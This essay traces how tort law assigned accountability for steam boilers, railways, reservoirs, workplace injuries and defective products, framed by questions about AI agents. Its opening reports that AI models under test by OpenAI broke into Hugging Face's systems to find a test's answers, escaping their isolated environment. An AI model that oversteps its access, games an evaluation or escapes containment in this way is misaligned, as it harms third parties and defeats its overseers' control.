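# Does a more powerful tool change who is accountable? From steam boilers to AI agents

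## What would it mean for accountability to change?

Accountability for a tool means who must answer when it does harm, and to whom. When someone injures another person with a hammer, the person who used it is accountable, unless the injury happened because the head flew off the handle. Accountability is harder to assign when a company's AI agent breaks into another company's computers. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking for the answers to a test, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described signs of trouble that OpenAI had missed. In a case like this, one team may have trained the model, another may have set its task, and a third may have built the isolated environment that failed to contain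 it, and perhaps none of them chose the break-in.

When a new generation of tools can do more harm than the last, do the people who make, own and use those tools have to answer for more? English judges faced a version of this question with the steam locomotive and later the motor car. *Tort Law, Risk, and Technological Innovation in England* (Oliphant, 2014), a history of how the law of civil wrongs responded to machines, describes how courts had to decide whether the greater risks of these vehicles justified a stricter rule than the one for horse-drawn coaches. Any answer depends on what "more harm" and "answer for more" mean, and both phrases are ambiguous.

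### Answering, deserving blame and paying

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the political scientist Mark Bovens, defines accountability in the sense that matters here, as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", which may be a court, a parliament, an auditor or even a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences, such as a fine, a forced resignation, a ruined reputation or a veto on its plans.

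Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include the threat of consequences. Bovens includes it because otherwise being answerable would be no different from volunteering information. By his test, a company that publishes a frank report on its own accident is transparent, but it is accountable only if somebody in particular can question the report and act on it.

People are morally responsible for something when it is appropriate to blame or praise them for it, regardless of the law. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter on AI ethics, gives the example of a scientist carrying a glass tube of poison. A fly gets in her eye, she stumbles, the tube breaks and her colleagues die. She caused the deaths, but few people would condemn her. If she had dropped the tube on purpose, she would deserve blame, even though the physical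 events would be nearly the same. The chapter also distinguishes the duties that come with a role, such as checking the tube for cracks beforehand. A scientist who skipped that check is open to blame even if she never meant to hurt anyone. Much of the argument about tool-makers concerns failures of this kind.

Blame can be hard to place for two reasons. Philosophers speak of "many hands" when many people each contributed a small part to a harm. The chapter's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. One crew member had left the doors open, another had not checked them, and the designers had also made mistakes. Several people were to blame, but it was hard to work out how much blame each deserved. In a "responsibility gap", by contrast, no human seems fairly to blame for the harm, because none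 could foresee or control what the machine did.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm or otherwise remedy it. It only partly overlaps with blame. A driver who races through an empty town at night may deserve blame but owe no damages, because nobody was hurt. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) points out that people who did not directly cause a harm may still have to answer or pay for it because they have the money, can explain what happened, or head the organisation. A court can therefore decide who pays without deciding who deserves blame, so the law's treatment of a dangerous machine does not settle what its owner ought to have answered for.

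Three legal rules recur throughout the history, and Oliphant has an early English example of each.

- Negligence is liability that arises only if the defendant failed to take reasonable care. A coachman who carelessly drove into another traveller was liable on this ground.
- Strict liability is liability for a harm however careful the defendant was. In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868) the owner of a reservoir had to compensate a neighbour whose mine it flooded, although he had not himself been negligent.
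- Vicarious liability is liability for another's wrong. The victim of a careless coachman could claim against the coachman's employer.

Victims had a practical reason to pursue the employer, since the coachman was rarely worth suing. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay the full damages judgment-proof. Because he cannot pay in full, the threat of liability deters him too little. Vicarious liability let victims collect from an employer who had the money. They still had to show that the coachman had been careless, so the rule was no stricter than before.

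### Four kinds of scale

"More harmful" can mean at least four things. Severity is how bad a single accident can be. Reach is how many people the tool touches. Speed is how fast the harm spreads once it starts. Correlated failure means many copies of the tool fail together. A tool can be high on one and low on another.

A reservoir can do severe harm, but only to people in the water's path. At least 238 people died when a dam belonging to the Sheffield Waterworks Company gave way in 1864. The railways exposed people across the whole country to danger. By Oliphant's figures, about 1,300 people died on them each year between 1872 and 1875, and more than 4,000 were injured. Over half of the casualties were railway employees. The yearly death toll could be more than five times that of the Sheffield flood without any single crash being as deadly.

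How fast a tool does harm is separate from how severe the harm is. A billing program with one wrong setting might send out ten thousand small, refundable overcharges in a minute, while a factory might poison a river over thirty years and kill people. Correlated failure is also separate from severity. A flaw in a calendar program could show the wrong date on every phone on the same morning and do hardly any damage. Cars are far deadlier, but one driver's mistake does not make a million other drivers repeat it.

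Correlation is the least intuitive of the four. If a thousand machines each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious failure in any given year, the expected number of failures is one a year, whether or not the failures are linked. If the machines fail independently, most years bring none, one or two failures, and the chance of more than five is about 6 in 10,000. If they all share one hidden flaw and can fail only together, then on average none fail in 999 years out of 1,000, and all thousand fail in the remaining year. An owner or insurer who could pay for one accident a year may be unable to pay for a thousand at once. Software is especially exposed to this risk because copies of a program are identical in a way that hammers are not.

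### Five ways in which accountability can change

In *Structuring a "Dense Complexity"*, an essay on American administrative law, Mashaw (2005) argues that the complaint about "unaccountable bureaucrats" is always false, because officials answer to somebody, for something, under some procedure. Critics who make the complaint want a different arrangement. His point also applies to tools, because people who claim that nobody answers for a machine usually mean that the wrong person answers for it, or that whoever answers is accountable for too little. Cooper and colleagues, building on Bovens, break accountability down into who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. For tools that injure people, five things can change.

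1. Who must answer. The circle may widen from the person holding the tool to that person's employer, the tool's owner or its manufacturer. It may also shrink, if the law shields one of them.
2. For which acts. Using a tool carelessly is one act. Designing it badly, skipping its maintenance, selling it to a child and hiring an untrained operator are others, and a court or legislature can add any of them to the list or leave it off.
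3. By what standard. Strict liability may replace negligence. The standard can also rise while the words of the rule stay the same, since reasonable care with dynamite demands more than reasonable care with bricks.
4. Before or after the harm. A victim can sue only after an injury, whereas an inspector can demand to see test results while the machine is still harmless and refuse permission to run it.
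5. With whose money. The wrongdoer may pay, or an employer, an insurer or the taxpayer. If none of them does, the victim bears the loss. A liability cap, a legal limit on what the responsible party must pay, leaves any loss above the limit to somebody else.

The fourth item doesn't quite fit Bovens's view of accountability as something that happens after the fact, but the mismatch is mostly verbal. An engineer who shows an inspector the results of a boiler test is accounting for work already done, even though the boiler has not yet hurt anyone, and Bovens himself counts the power to block a decision among the possible consequences. The rules for English reservoirs combined accountability before and after harm. After a dam at Holmfirth in Yorkshire collapsed in 1852 and killed 78 people, Parliament would authorise new reservoirs only if the builder first accepted a duty to compensate the victims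 of any future breach.

The people who pay for a disaster may not be the people who are accountable for it in other ways. Oliphant records that dam disasters of this period generally led to public charitable appeals for the victims, so donors met part of the cost, even as a feeling grew that entrepreneurs should pay their way. Accountability can also increase in one respect and decrease in another, in which case "more accountable" is too coarse a description to be true or false. For example, a legislature can make an owner strictly liable and cap the damages in the same statute, so the owner answers for more accidents but may pay less for the worst one.

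The four kinds of scale probably affect different items in the list. Severe accidents and correlated failures should strain the money available for compensation, because they produce bills that no single defendant can meet. Speed should favour checks before the harm, because lawsuits come after it. Wide reach brings many claimants, which creates pressure for a general rule instead of case-by-case argument. These are expectations, and the record may not support them.

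A change in the law after a dangerous machine appears also doesn't prove that the danger caused it. Coaches travelled at 4 to 5 miles an hour in 1750 and at 10 to 14 by 1830. Accidents multiplied, and the courts moved towards a general liability for negligence. The greater danger was part of the reason, but Oliphant also points to legal procedure. Under the old rules, a victim could recover money from the employer only through a form of lawsuit in which negligence already mattered, and this encouraged the courts to widen its use. He holds that the risks of new technology helped to shape the law, but he does not treat the result as inevitable, because the law developed alongside other social systems and events outside it may sometimes have set off a change. The same five questions apply to each historical case, from the steam boiler to the automated machine, along with the question of whether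 greater harm changed the answers.

### Agents, tool calls and the "just a tool" argument

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions itself. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, uses two requests to show how an agent differs from a chatbot. A user who asks a chatbot for a draft email gets text back and decides whether to send it. A user who tells an agent to book the cheapest flight to next week's conference may hear nothing more until the agent has searched several airlines, compared prices, entered the card details and bought the ticket. The search and the payment are tool calls, which are requests by the agent to run another program. A sub-agent is an AI agent that another agent has started or instructed. By 2026, according to *Operational Agency* (2026), a single instruction to a commercial programming tool could start a team of sub-agents.

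A task may thus pass through a delegation chain, the sequence of people and systems between the original request and the final action. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, agents hand parts of a task to humans as well as to other agents. The developer builds an AI system and the deployer puts it to use, and they are often different companies. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) leaves open whether responsibility for an agent's conduct should lie with its owner, the user who triggered the action or the organisation that deployed it.

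The "just a tool" argument holds that AI is an instrument like a hammer, so the people who make and use it answer for what it does, as they would with any other instrument. Its supporters disagree about who bears more of the responsibility. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) reports that some commentators say the harm depends on the user. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes a similar view of agents. It treats the agent as a proxy for its designer's intent, with a duty to shield the user from harm, but gives the user final responsibility for using the chain at all.

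## Did steam engines, railways and factories make their owners answer for more?

Centuries before the steam engine, English law made owners pay when their property killed someone. If a cart, a horse or a mill wheel caused a death, the inquest jury valued the object, and the owner had to pay that sum to the Crown, or to a local lord who held the right to collect it. Lawyers called the object a deodand, from the Latin for "to be given to God", because the proceeds once went, at least in theory, to pious uses. This was a crude form of strict liability, since the owner had to pay even if he had been careful. The dead person's family had no right to the money. By the eighteenth century most juries treated the deodand as a formality and set the value at a few shillings or less.

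### The deodand and the railways

Steam accidents brought the deodand back into use. After a boiler exploded on the steamship *Victoria* in 1838, an inquest jury set a deodand of £1,500. On Christmas Eve 1841 a Great Western Railway train ran into a landslip in Sonning Cutting, near Reading. Nine people died, all of them poorer passengers travelling in open wagons close to the engine, and the jury set a deodand of £1,000.

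Juries had few ways other than the deodand to make a company pay for a death. English judges had held since 1808 that nobody could sue over the death of another person, so a railway that would have owed damages to a passenger for carelessly breaking his leg owed his widow nothing if it carelessly killed him. A large deodand at least punished the company. The companies challenged the awards, and the higher courts quashed many of the biggest on technical grounds.

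Parliament abolished the deodand in 1846. Railway companies stood to gain from this, but the deodand was also hard to defend on principle. A jury could set almost any sum without finding that the company had done anything wrong, and the sum had no relation to the family's loss. Lord Campbell, who promoted the abolition, insisted on a second measure alongside it, which became the Fatal Accidents Act of the same year and allowed close relatives of the dead person to recover damages. They had to prove that somebody's wrongful act or neglect had caused the death, and they could claim only if the victim could have done so had he lived.

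So the railways became accountable to bereaved families, who had much more reason to pursue them than the Crown did. They were also no longer liable for deaths that were nobody's fault. The new right to sue helped railway workers very little.

### Steamboat boilers in the United States

In the United States, the trouble with steam was mostly on rivers. The historian Louis Hunter estimated that boiler explosions on US steamboats killed about 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848. State governments acted first. Alabama required inspections in 1826, and several other states copied it. But *The Future Of An Explosion*, in Invention & Technology, explains that a state could regulate only travel within its own borders, and that the laws had almost no effect.

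According to the historian of technology John G. Burke in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), public outcry and the efforts of scientifically trained people gradually weakened the belief that an owner's self-interest was enough to keep passengers safe. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (1994), by the economists Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, retells the history with better data and more doubt about the benefits of regulation. In both accounts, Congress reacted to particular disasters. An explosion in New York harbour in 1824 killed 13 people and led to a bill that did not pass. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* blew up near Memphis, killing about 60, and the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers burst. Historians regard this as the first federal research grant. In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151,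 and Congress passed a safety law within three months.

The U.S. Congress' *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* (1838) required steamboat owners to have their hulls inspected every year and their boilers every six months, and to employ enough experienced engineers. A captain, engineer or pilot whose negligence killed someone was guilty of manslaughter and faced up to ten years' hard labour. If a passenger sued over a burst boiler, the court had to presume negligence until the owner disproved it. This was not strict liability, because an owner who had been careful could still escape. But the presumption was important in principle, because an explosion tends to destroy the evidence of its cause and often kills the witnesses, which makes negligence hard to prove.

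The law now made steamboat owners and their crews answer for much more than before, but little changed in practice. Langlois and colleagues call the inspection system "rather toothless". The owner paid each inspector a five-dollar fee, which was the inspector's only income from the job, and Congress had set no criteria for the boiler to meet. Few passengers sued, partly because people were not used to suing and partly because many owners could not have paid damages. A presumption of negligence did not help passengers if the explosion had destroyed the owner's main asset.

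The criminal provision had some force. In 1853 the Circuit Court for the Southern District of New York heard the case of a steamboat captain indicted for manslaughter under the 1838 Act (*United States v. Farnham*). The prosecution did not have to show that he had misbehaved wilfully, and he was responsible for the proper conduct of the engineer and the pilot unless someone had expressly made their authority independent of his.

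In August 1852 the U.S. Congress replaced the inspection system for passenger steamers with a far more demanding one. Inspectors had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water under pressure, which is safer than using steam because a boiler that fails under cold water leaks instead of exploding. For a high-pressure boiler the test pressure was one and a half times the working pressure, so a new boiler of standard size and strength had to withstand 165 pounds per square inch before it could run at 110. Engineers and pilots needed a licence, which the inspectors could revoke for negligence. Boilermakers had to use iron plates stamped with the manufacturer's name and the quality of the metal. Anyone who deliberately overloaded a safety valve risked a fine and up to eighteen months in prison.

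The inspectors now had to answer for their own work too. They drew salaries, and owners paid inspection fees to the customs collector, so inspectors no longer depended on the owners' goodwill. Nine supervising inspectors oversaw the local boards, and an inspector who knowingly signed a false certificate could go to prison. In the Act's first year, Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* complained that inspectors were too easy on owners, and told them that the public now held them more responsible than anybody else for accidents caused by bad boilers and careless engineers.

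Owners who broke the safety rules or ran a boat with known defects still had to compensate injured passengers in full. Langlois and colleagues write that Congress also dropped the presumption of negligence at the owners' urging, but the 1852 Act repealed only earlier provisions that conflicted with it.

The figures below cover the western rivers (the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries). They come from multiplying the yearly accident rates in Langlois and colleagues by the distances passengers and crew travelled.

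| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1834–38 | 53 | 634 | 273 |
| 1839–43 | 39 | 316 | 81 |
| 1848–52 | 69 | 899 | 106 |
| 1853–57 | 29 | 232 | 19 |
| 1858–60 (three years) | 18 | 346 | 42 |

The 1838 Act probably did not cause the large fall that followed it. Explosions per mile had been dropping since the 1820s as boilermakers and engineers learned their trade, and the *Moselle* accounts for a large share of the deaths in the earlier period. Once Langlois and colleagues allowed for the trend, they found no effect of the Act.

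After the 1852 Act, however, explosions fell by more than half in five years while traffic grew by nearly half. The estimated effect of the Act held up in every statistical test the study ran. The study estimates that if the earlier trend had continued, there would have been about 130 explosions between 1853 and 1860, but there were 47. It attributes the drop mainly to the pressure tests.

This needs some caution, because better water gauges and a pump that kept the boilers full while a boat was docked were spreading at about the same time. The paper suggests that government research on boilers may have saved more lives than government inspection did. It also argues that the rivers were never out of control, because boilers had been getting safer per mile from the start. Explosions per mile did fall, but deaths per mile were higher in the five years before the 1852 Act than in the five years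 after the 1838 Act, presumably because the boats had grown larger and more crowded. A correspondent of *Scientific American* therefore had some basis for remembering disasters as "constantly on the increase" before 1852. Disasters also continued after inspection began. In April 1865 the boilers of the *Sultana*, a grossly overloaded steamer carrying Union soldiers home from prison camps, exploded upstream of Memphis and killed well over a thousand people.

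The comparison between the two Acts is still one of the more useful pieces of evidence from this period. The 1838 Act relied heavily on threatening owners and crews with consequences after an explosion, backed by weak inspection, and the threats did little. The other Act seems to have worked, and it forced owners to prove that a boiler was sound before they lit the fire.

### Rylands v Fletcher and the dams

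English judges were meanwhile deciding who should pay when a reservoir burst. In *Rylands v. Fletcher*, a Lancashire mill owner had hired engineers and contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts under the site but did not seal them properly, and when the reservoir filled, the water broke through into a neighbour's coal mine. Under the negligence rules of the time, the mill owner would have had a good chance of escaping liability, because owners did not normally answer for the mistakes of independent contractors.

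Justice Blackburn held him liable anyway in 1866, and the House of Lords agreed two years later. Blackburn's principle was that a person who collects something on his land for his own purposes must keep it in "at his peril" if it is likely to do mischief should it escape, and must pay for the natural consequences if it does.

Nobody died in the flooded mine, so the historian Brian Simpson looked to the dam failures at Holmfirth and Sheffield to explain the ruling. Parliament already required the builders of reservoirs it authorised to compensate flood victims, and after those failures there were proposals to make this duty part of the general law. Oliphant notes that the sponsors dropped the idea in 1867, just after Blackburn's judgment. The mill reservoir stood on private land and had not needed Parliament's permission, so the judges could be seen as giving its neighbours the protection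 that neighbours of a public waterworks already had. The timing is suggestive, but the judges did not give this as their reason, and other historians, including Gary Schwartz, have criticised Simpson's account.

The best argument for strict liability at the time came from another judge, Baron Bramwell. Defendants often argued that their dangerous activities benefited the public. Bramwell replied that if an activity does more good than harm, the people who gain from it can afford to compensate the people who lose. Suppose a reservoir earns its owner £1,000 a year and does £300 of damage to the neighbours in an average year. He can pay them and still make £700. If the damage averages £1,200, liability will force him to close a reservoir he would otherwise have kept open. That is the right result, because the reservoir was making the community poorer.

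Most lawyers did not follow him. Sir Frederick Pollock, the leading English legal scholar at the end of the century, believed negligence was the unifying principle of accident law and eventually admitted that he regretted the *Rylands* decision. American courts and scholars attacked it immediately.

### Railways and the duty to take care

Blackburn's judgment in *Rylands* gave a reason not to apply the same rule to steam locomotives, even though they were heavy, fast and carried fire, and their owners ran them for profit. He said the rule did not cover ordinary traffic, because people who use the highway, or own property beside it, accept the risks that remain when everyone takes care.

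In *Readhead v. Midland Railway* (1869), a passenger had been injured when a wheel broke because of a flaw inside the metal that no inspection could have found. He argued that the company had in effect promised him a sound carriage. The court held that it had promised only reasonable care, because it would be unjust to read into a ticket an obligation that no railway could perform. Blackburn had dissented in the passenger's favour at an earlier stage, so he evidently did not think that railway passengers had accepted every risk of the journey. Companies that carried goods had long been strictly liable for them, so a merchant could recover for goods damaged in a blameless accident even though a passenger injured in the same accident could not.

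Farmers who lost crops to sparks from passing engines did no better. In 1868 Blackburn held a railway strictly liable for a burned haystack, but only because Parliament had not authorised it to use steam. Where Parliament had authorised the locomotives, a farmer had to prove negligence. Oliphant observes that this exception soon became the general rule, since nearly every railway needed such authority. In 1905 Parliament partly reversed this by making railway companies compensate farmers for fires even if no one had been careless, with payment capped at £100.

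The courts were inconsistent even about steam. In 1880 they held the owner of a traction engine, a steam-powered road vehicle, strictly liable for setting fire to a haystack. Lord Justice Bramwell said that anyone who profits from a dangerous machine should pay for the damage it causes, and that if he cannot afford to, the machine should not run. Lawyers expected the courts to treat motor vehicles the same way. But in 1909 a woman who had hurt her foot when a London motor bus skidded into a lamp standard lost her case because she could not prove that the driver had been careless. The Court of Appeal did not think motor buses were dangerous or unmanageable enough to justify strict liability. Negligence has governed English road accidents ever since, including in the mid-1960s, when they killed nearly 8,000 people a year.

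Railways could still face enormous bills, because they had to pay for harm caused by their employees' negligence in every collision, and passengers sued constantly. Reasonable care also required more of a railway than of a coachman. Railways answered for more accidents than any earlier business had because they caused more of them, but no rule held them to a stricter standard to match their greater danger.

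### Injured workers and the fellow-servant rule

The law treated railway employees, who made up most of the casualties, much worse than passengers. The rule responsible came from *Priestley v. Fowler* (1837). Charles Priestley was delivering meat for his employer, a butcher, when the overloaded van broke down and he fractured his thigh. He sued, and a jury awarded him £100, but the judges overturned the award. Lord Abinger worried that holding the master liable would carry the courts "to an alarming extent". He said a master might then have to pay because a chambermaid had put a servant into a damp bed, or because the cook had not cleaned the pans.

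The doctrine of common employment, which Americans call the fellow-servant rule, grew out of this case. It made an exception to vicarious liability when one employee carelessly injured another who worked for the same employer, on the theory that every worker agrees in advance to accept the risk of his colleagues' mistakes.

The leading American case, *Farwell v. Boston and Worcester Railroad* (1842), involved a powerful machine. Nicholas Farwell was driving a railway engine in Massachusetts when it ran off the track because a switchman had left the points set the wrong way, and a wheel crushed his hand. Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw gave two reasons for refusing him damages. The first was that dangerous jobs pay more, so the railway had already paid Farwell for the risk in his wages, which were higher than he had earned as a machinist. The second was that workers are well placed to watch each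 other and to report a careless colleague or quit, so denying them compensation encourages safety.

Both reasons are weak when applied to a railway. Farwell couldn't supervise a switchman further down the line. The wages argument depends on workers knowing the risks and having other jobs to go to, and the extra pay doesn't help a man who loses a hand after he has spent it on rent. If a passenger on the same train had lost a hand through the same mistake, the company would have had to pay him.

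Employers had two other defences. A worker who had been even slightly careless himself recovered nothing, and neither did one who had knowingly accepted a danger. Fear of dismissal kept many from suing. Oliphant adds that judges tended to believe that careless workmen caused most industrial accidents, and therefore that workmen, rather than employers, needed deterring. Successful claims were rare. In 1840 a young mill worker whose arm had caught in unguarded machinery won £100, but a rich philanthropist backed her, and the legal costs came to £500.

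The rule also weakened the bargain of 1846. A family could sue over a death only if the dead man could have sued had he lived, and a man injured by a workmate could not sue his employer. In *Hutchinson v. York, Newcastle and Berwick Railway* (1850), the estate of a railwayman killed in a collision caused by his colleagues claimed under the new Act. The court rejected the claim and stated the doctrine of common employment clearly for the first time. Before 1846 an inquest jury could at least have imposed a deodand on the engine. Afterwards the company owed nothing for such a death unless it had itself been at fault, for example by hiring someone it knew to be incompetent.

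In one sense, industry had taken away protection that workers once enjoyed, though that protection had not come from accident law. Before factories, many employees were servants who lived with their masters, and a master had to keep housing, feeding and paying an injured servant until the term of service ended. The parish supported others under the poor law. Factory hands worked by the day or the month and had no such claim on their employers, and from 1834 the government tried to confine poor relief to the workhouse. Simpson thought that workers turned to the courts because these older supports were disappearing. Priestley's was the first recorded English claim by an employee against an employer.

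Criminal law occasionally offered an alternative. After a boiler explosion at Bolton killed fourteen people, the engineer William Fairbairn described the boiler's defects to a jury, which returned a verdict of manslaughter against one of the partners in the business, according to a biography of Fairbairn on Electric Scotland. The jurors also asked for his report to be sent to the Home Secretary, hoping it would lead to legislation. Stationary boilers kept exploding for decades, killing more than a thousand people in Britain between 1865 and 1882.

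### Workers' compensation

Miners' unions challenged the fellow-servant rule in the courts in the 1850s and 1860s and lost. They did better in Parliament after 1867, when more working men gained the vote. The first trade unionists won seats in 1874, and Parliament passed the Employers' Liability Act in 1880, after an election in which employers' liability was an issue. The Act removed the fellow-servant defence in some situations, such as when the careless colleague was a supervisor, but a worker still had to prove that somebody had been negligent.

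The more radical solution was to compensate injured workers regardless of negligence. Germany set up compulsory accident insurance for industrial workers in 1884. Britain followed with the Workmen's Compensation Act of 1897, which covered railways, factories, mines and other dangerous trades. An employer had to pay for any injury that arose out of and in the course of the job, even if it was a fellow worker's fault or nobody's. In return, the payments were limited. A disabled worker received up to half his previous wages, to a maximum of £1 a week. The family of a man who died received three years' wages, but no less than £150 and no more than £300.

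A labourer earning 30 shillings a week received 15 shillings a week if he was totally disabled, and his family received £234 if he died. He got nothing for pain, disfigurement or the other half of his wages. Under the old law he could in principle have recovered all of these if he found a lawyer, proved negligence and overcame three defences. Most injured workers could not do this, so they were much better off with a small but certain payment. The few with a strong case and a solvent employer could end up with less, though Britain let them sue instead if the employer was personally at fault. Most American states adopted similar schemes from 1911 onwards, but took away the right to sue the employer altogether.

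Employers also benefited. They now paid for every serious accident, but the amounts were predictable enough to insure against, and a sympathetic jury could no longer award an injured man a fortune. The legislature had made them liable for more accidents, but for a smaller share of the loss from each. This change came with the Act of 1897, sixty years after Priestley's claim, and the factories were dangerous throughout those years.

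### Subsidy or technology?

Historians have argued since the 1970s about why American courts adopted negligence as the test for liability in the nineteenth century. In *The Transformation of American Law* (1977), Morton Horwitz argued that the older law had usually made people pay for the harm they caused, even if they had been careful, and that judges relaxed it to help canals, mills and railways grow. He saw this as a hidden subsidy to industry. To give railways public money, legislators would have had to raise taxes and defend them, whereas judges could leave the cost of accidents with the victims, who tended to be poor. Lawrence Friedman had taken a similar view in *A History of American Law* (1973), arguing that young companies were short of capital and that damages for every accident might have ruined them.

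Schwartz read the nineteenth-century appeal decisions of California and New Hampshire and reported in 1981 that judges there had usually been generous to people hurt by railways. They demanded a high degree of care and were slow to reject a claim because the victim had also been careless. Schwartz also doubted that there had ever been a general rule of strict liability for judges to abandon. If he was right, there was little to explain except the courts' harsh treatment of injured employees, which he accepted had occurred.

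The English record fits neither side very well. Coach passengers already had to prove negligence in 1797, before there were any railways to protect, which counts against Horwitz. But the treatment of railway sparks looks very much like a subsidy. So does Lord Abinger's alarm at how far liability might extend, although the defendant in his case was a butcher, not an industrialist. Bramwell plainly was not trying to save industry money, since he wanted the owners of railways and traction engines to pay in full for the damage their machines caused. Yet he was also among the firmest defenders of the fellow-servant rule, because he believed that workers had freely contracted for their risks.

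Gifford (2018), in *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions*, offers a third explanation. He thinks that the earlier debate concentrated too much on which social class the judges meant to favour, and that the machines themselves drove the change. In his model a new technology affects the law of accidents through four factors:

- how frequently it injures people,
- how severe the injuries are,
- how difficult it is to prove a claim,
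- how useful society takes the technology to be.

Together these decide which of three standards the law adopts: strict liability, negligence, or no-fault liability with limited damages, as in workers' compensation.

His account of the railways shows how the selection works. He argues that strict liability prevailed in pre-industrial America but cost very little, because people seldom brought claims for accidental injury. Locomotives crushed bodies with a force that people and animals rarely matched, so strict liability would have become hugely expensive. Because Americans also regarded railways as extremely valuable, the courts moved to negligence, which reduces the total bill by dismissing claims where nobody was at fault. One can extend the logic to factories. Negligence works less well when injuries are so common and their causes so tangled that proving fault costs more than most claims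 are worth. A fixed payment without proof of fault then makes sense, and the limit on damages keeps the total affordable.

If this is right, greater danger led to a legal standard under which owners were liable less often, not more often as we would naturally expect, provided people wanted the machine badly enough.

Gifford's model fits railway passengers and the eventual arrival of workers' compensation reasonably well. He writes about American law, but English cases are a fair test for anyone who wants to generalise from the model. It fits reservoirs less easily. A burst dam was as severe as any accident of the period, and the public valued clean water at least as much as railways, yet the English courts chose strict liability. The rarity of dam failures may explain this, since a strict rule cost the industry little in an ordinary year. Victims also had no trouble proving where the water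 had come from. But Gifford does not assign his four factors fixed weights in advance, and almost any model with four factors can be made to fit a case by giving more weight to whichever factor suits it.

Negligence was hard to prove in steamboat accidents, so in 1838 Congress presumed it, an intermediate rule that is not among the three standards. Gifford's model also leaves out inspection, because he considers only whether a victim must prove fault and how much the victim can recover. Yet inspection was the measure that probably saved lives, and it was the largest change in what steamboat owners had to answer for.

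The fellow-servant rule is the hardest case for Gifford. If a switchman caused a derailment that hurt a passenger and a brakeman on the same train, the passenger could recover damages but the brakeman could not. The machine, the severity, the evidence and the usefulness of the railway were the same for both. The explanation that employees were hurt more often, and so would have cost the railways more to compensate, is a version of the subsidy theory. Gifford acknowledges that politics, ideology and economic position also affect the law. Here they seem to have mattered more than the locomotive, and in Britain the rule began to weaken only after working men had the vote.

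## How did responsibility reach the manufacturer, and why did software lag behind?

The defendants in the steam-age cases were nearly all owners and operators, such as railway companies, steamboat captains and mill owners with reservoirs. The firms that built the machines seldom appeared in court, although they had chosen the metal and drawn the plans. A rule called privity of contract protected them. It allowed only someone who had a contract with the seller to sue over a defect, so when a manufacturer sold through dealers, only the dealers could sue it.

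### Privity and the Buick wheel

The leading English case was *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842). A mail coach broke down and left its driver lame for life. Wright had promised the Postmaster General, not the driver, to keep the coach in repair, so the driver lost. Lord Abinger, who had overturned Charles Priestley's award against the butcher five years earlier, again worried about where liability would stop. He said that if the driver could sue, so could every passenger and even a passerby injured when a coach overturned.

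American courts adopted the rule and then made exceptions to it. In 1852 New York's highest court let a woman sue a drug manufacturer who had labelled a jar of belladonna, a poison, as extract of dandelion. This exception covered things that endanger life by their nature. Later judges extended it to a painter's scaffold and a coffee urn.

*MacPherson v. Buick Motor Company* (1916) overturned the rule. Donald MacPherson had bought a Buick from a dealer. The wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled, the car collapsed, and he was thrown out and injured. Buick had bought the wheel from another company, but there was evidence that Buick had not inspected it and that a reasonable inspection would have revealed the bad wood. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that if a product is reasonably certain to endanger life when carelessly made, and the maker knows that people other than the buyer will use it without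 further testing, the maker owes those people reasonable care. He pointed out that the dealer, the only person to whom Buick admitted owing a duty, was the one person who almost certainly would not use the car.

In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024), a scholar of accident law, credits the change to the car, which exposed the public to risks on a scale that people had not imagined before. Cardozo encouraged this reading by writing that precedents from the days of the stagecoach did not fit modern travel. But Chief Judge Willard Bartlett objected in his dissent, with good reason, that MacPherson's car was going eight miles an hour, and at that speed a rotten wheel was no more dangerous on a car than on a carriage. If the carriage maker was safe from strangers' lawsuits, Buick should have been too.

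I think Bartlett was right about the wheel, and would have been right about any wheel at that speed, but the rule he defended already had many exceptions, including one from a case about a coffee urn. The danger of cars in general gave Cardozo a strong reason to end the rule. He had another in how cars were sold, since almost every user now bought from a dealer rather than from the manufacturer.

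After MacPherson v. Buick, a manufacturer could owe damages to a person it had no contract with for failing to check a part that somebody else had made. MacPherson still had to prove negligence, as a railway passenger did, so Buick was not strictly liable.

### Exploding bottles and power tools

A victim who had to prove negligence needed evidence of what had gone wrong inside a factory she had never seen. In 1944 the Supreme Court of California heard the case of Gladys Escola, a waitress who was putting bottles of Coca-Cola into a refrigerator when one exploded and cut her hand deeply. She could not identify a particular mistake by the bottling company. The majority let her keep her damages because a sound bottle does not normally explode, so the jury could infer that someone had been careless.

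Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but argued that courts should stop pretending to look for carelessness and hold manufacturers strictly liable for injuries from defective products. He reasoned that the manufacturer was in the best position to reduce the danger, and that it could insure against the rest and spread the cost among its customers. If one bottle in a million causes an injury that costs $50,000, the manufacturer can add five cents to the price of each bottle to cover a loss that might ruin the injured person.

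Traynor based his argument for strict liability on the growing distance between producer and consumer. Ordinary buyers could no longer judge how a manufacturer had made something, and the process was often a trade secret. This only partly fits Sharkey's account, which presents strict liability as a response to mass-produced goods that could do harm on a far larger scale than handmade ones. A soda bottle is a mild hazard by the standards of accident law, so in the terms used earlier for scale, Traynor's argument concerned reach and hardly depended on severity.

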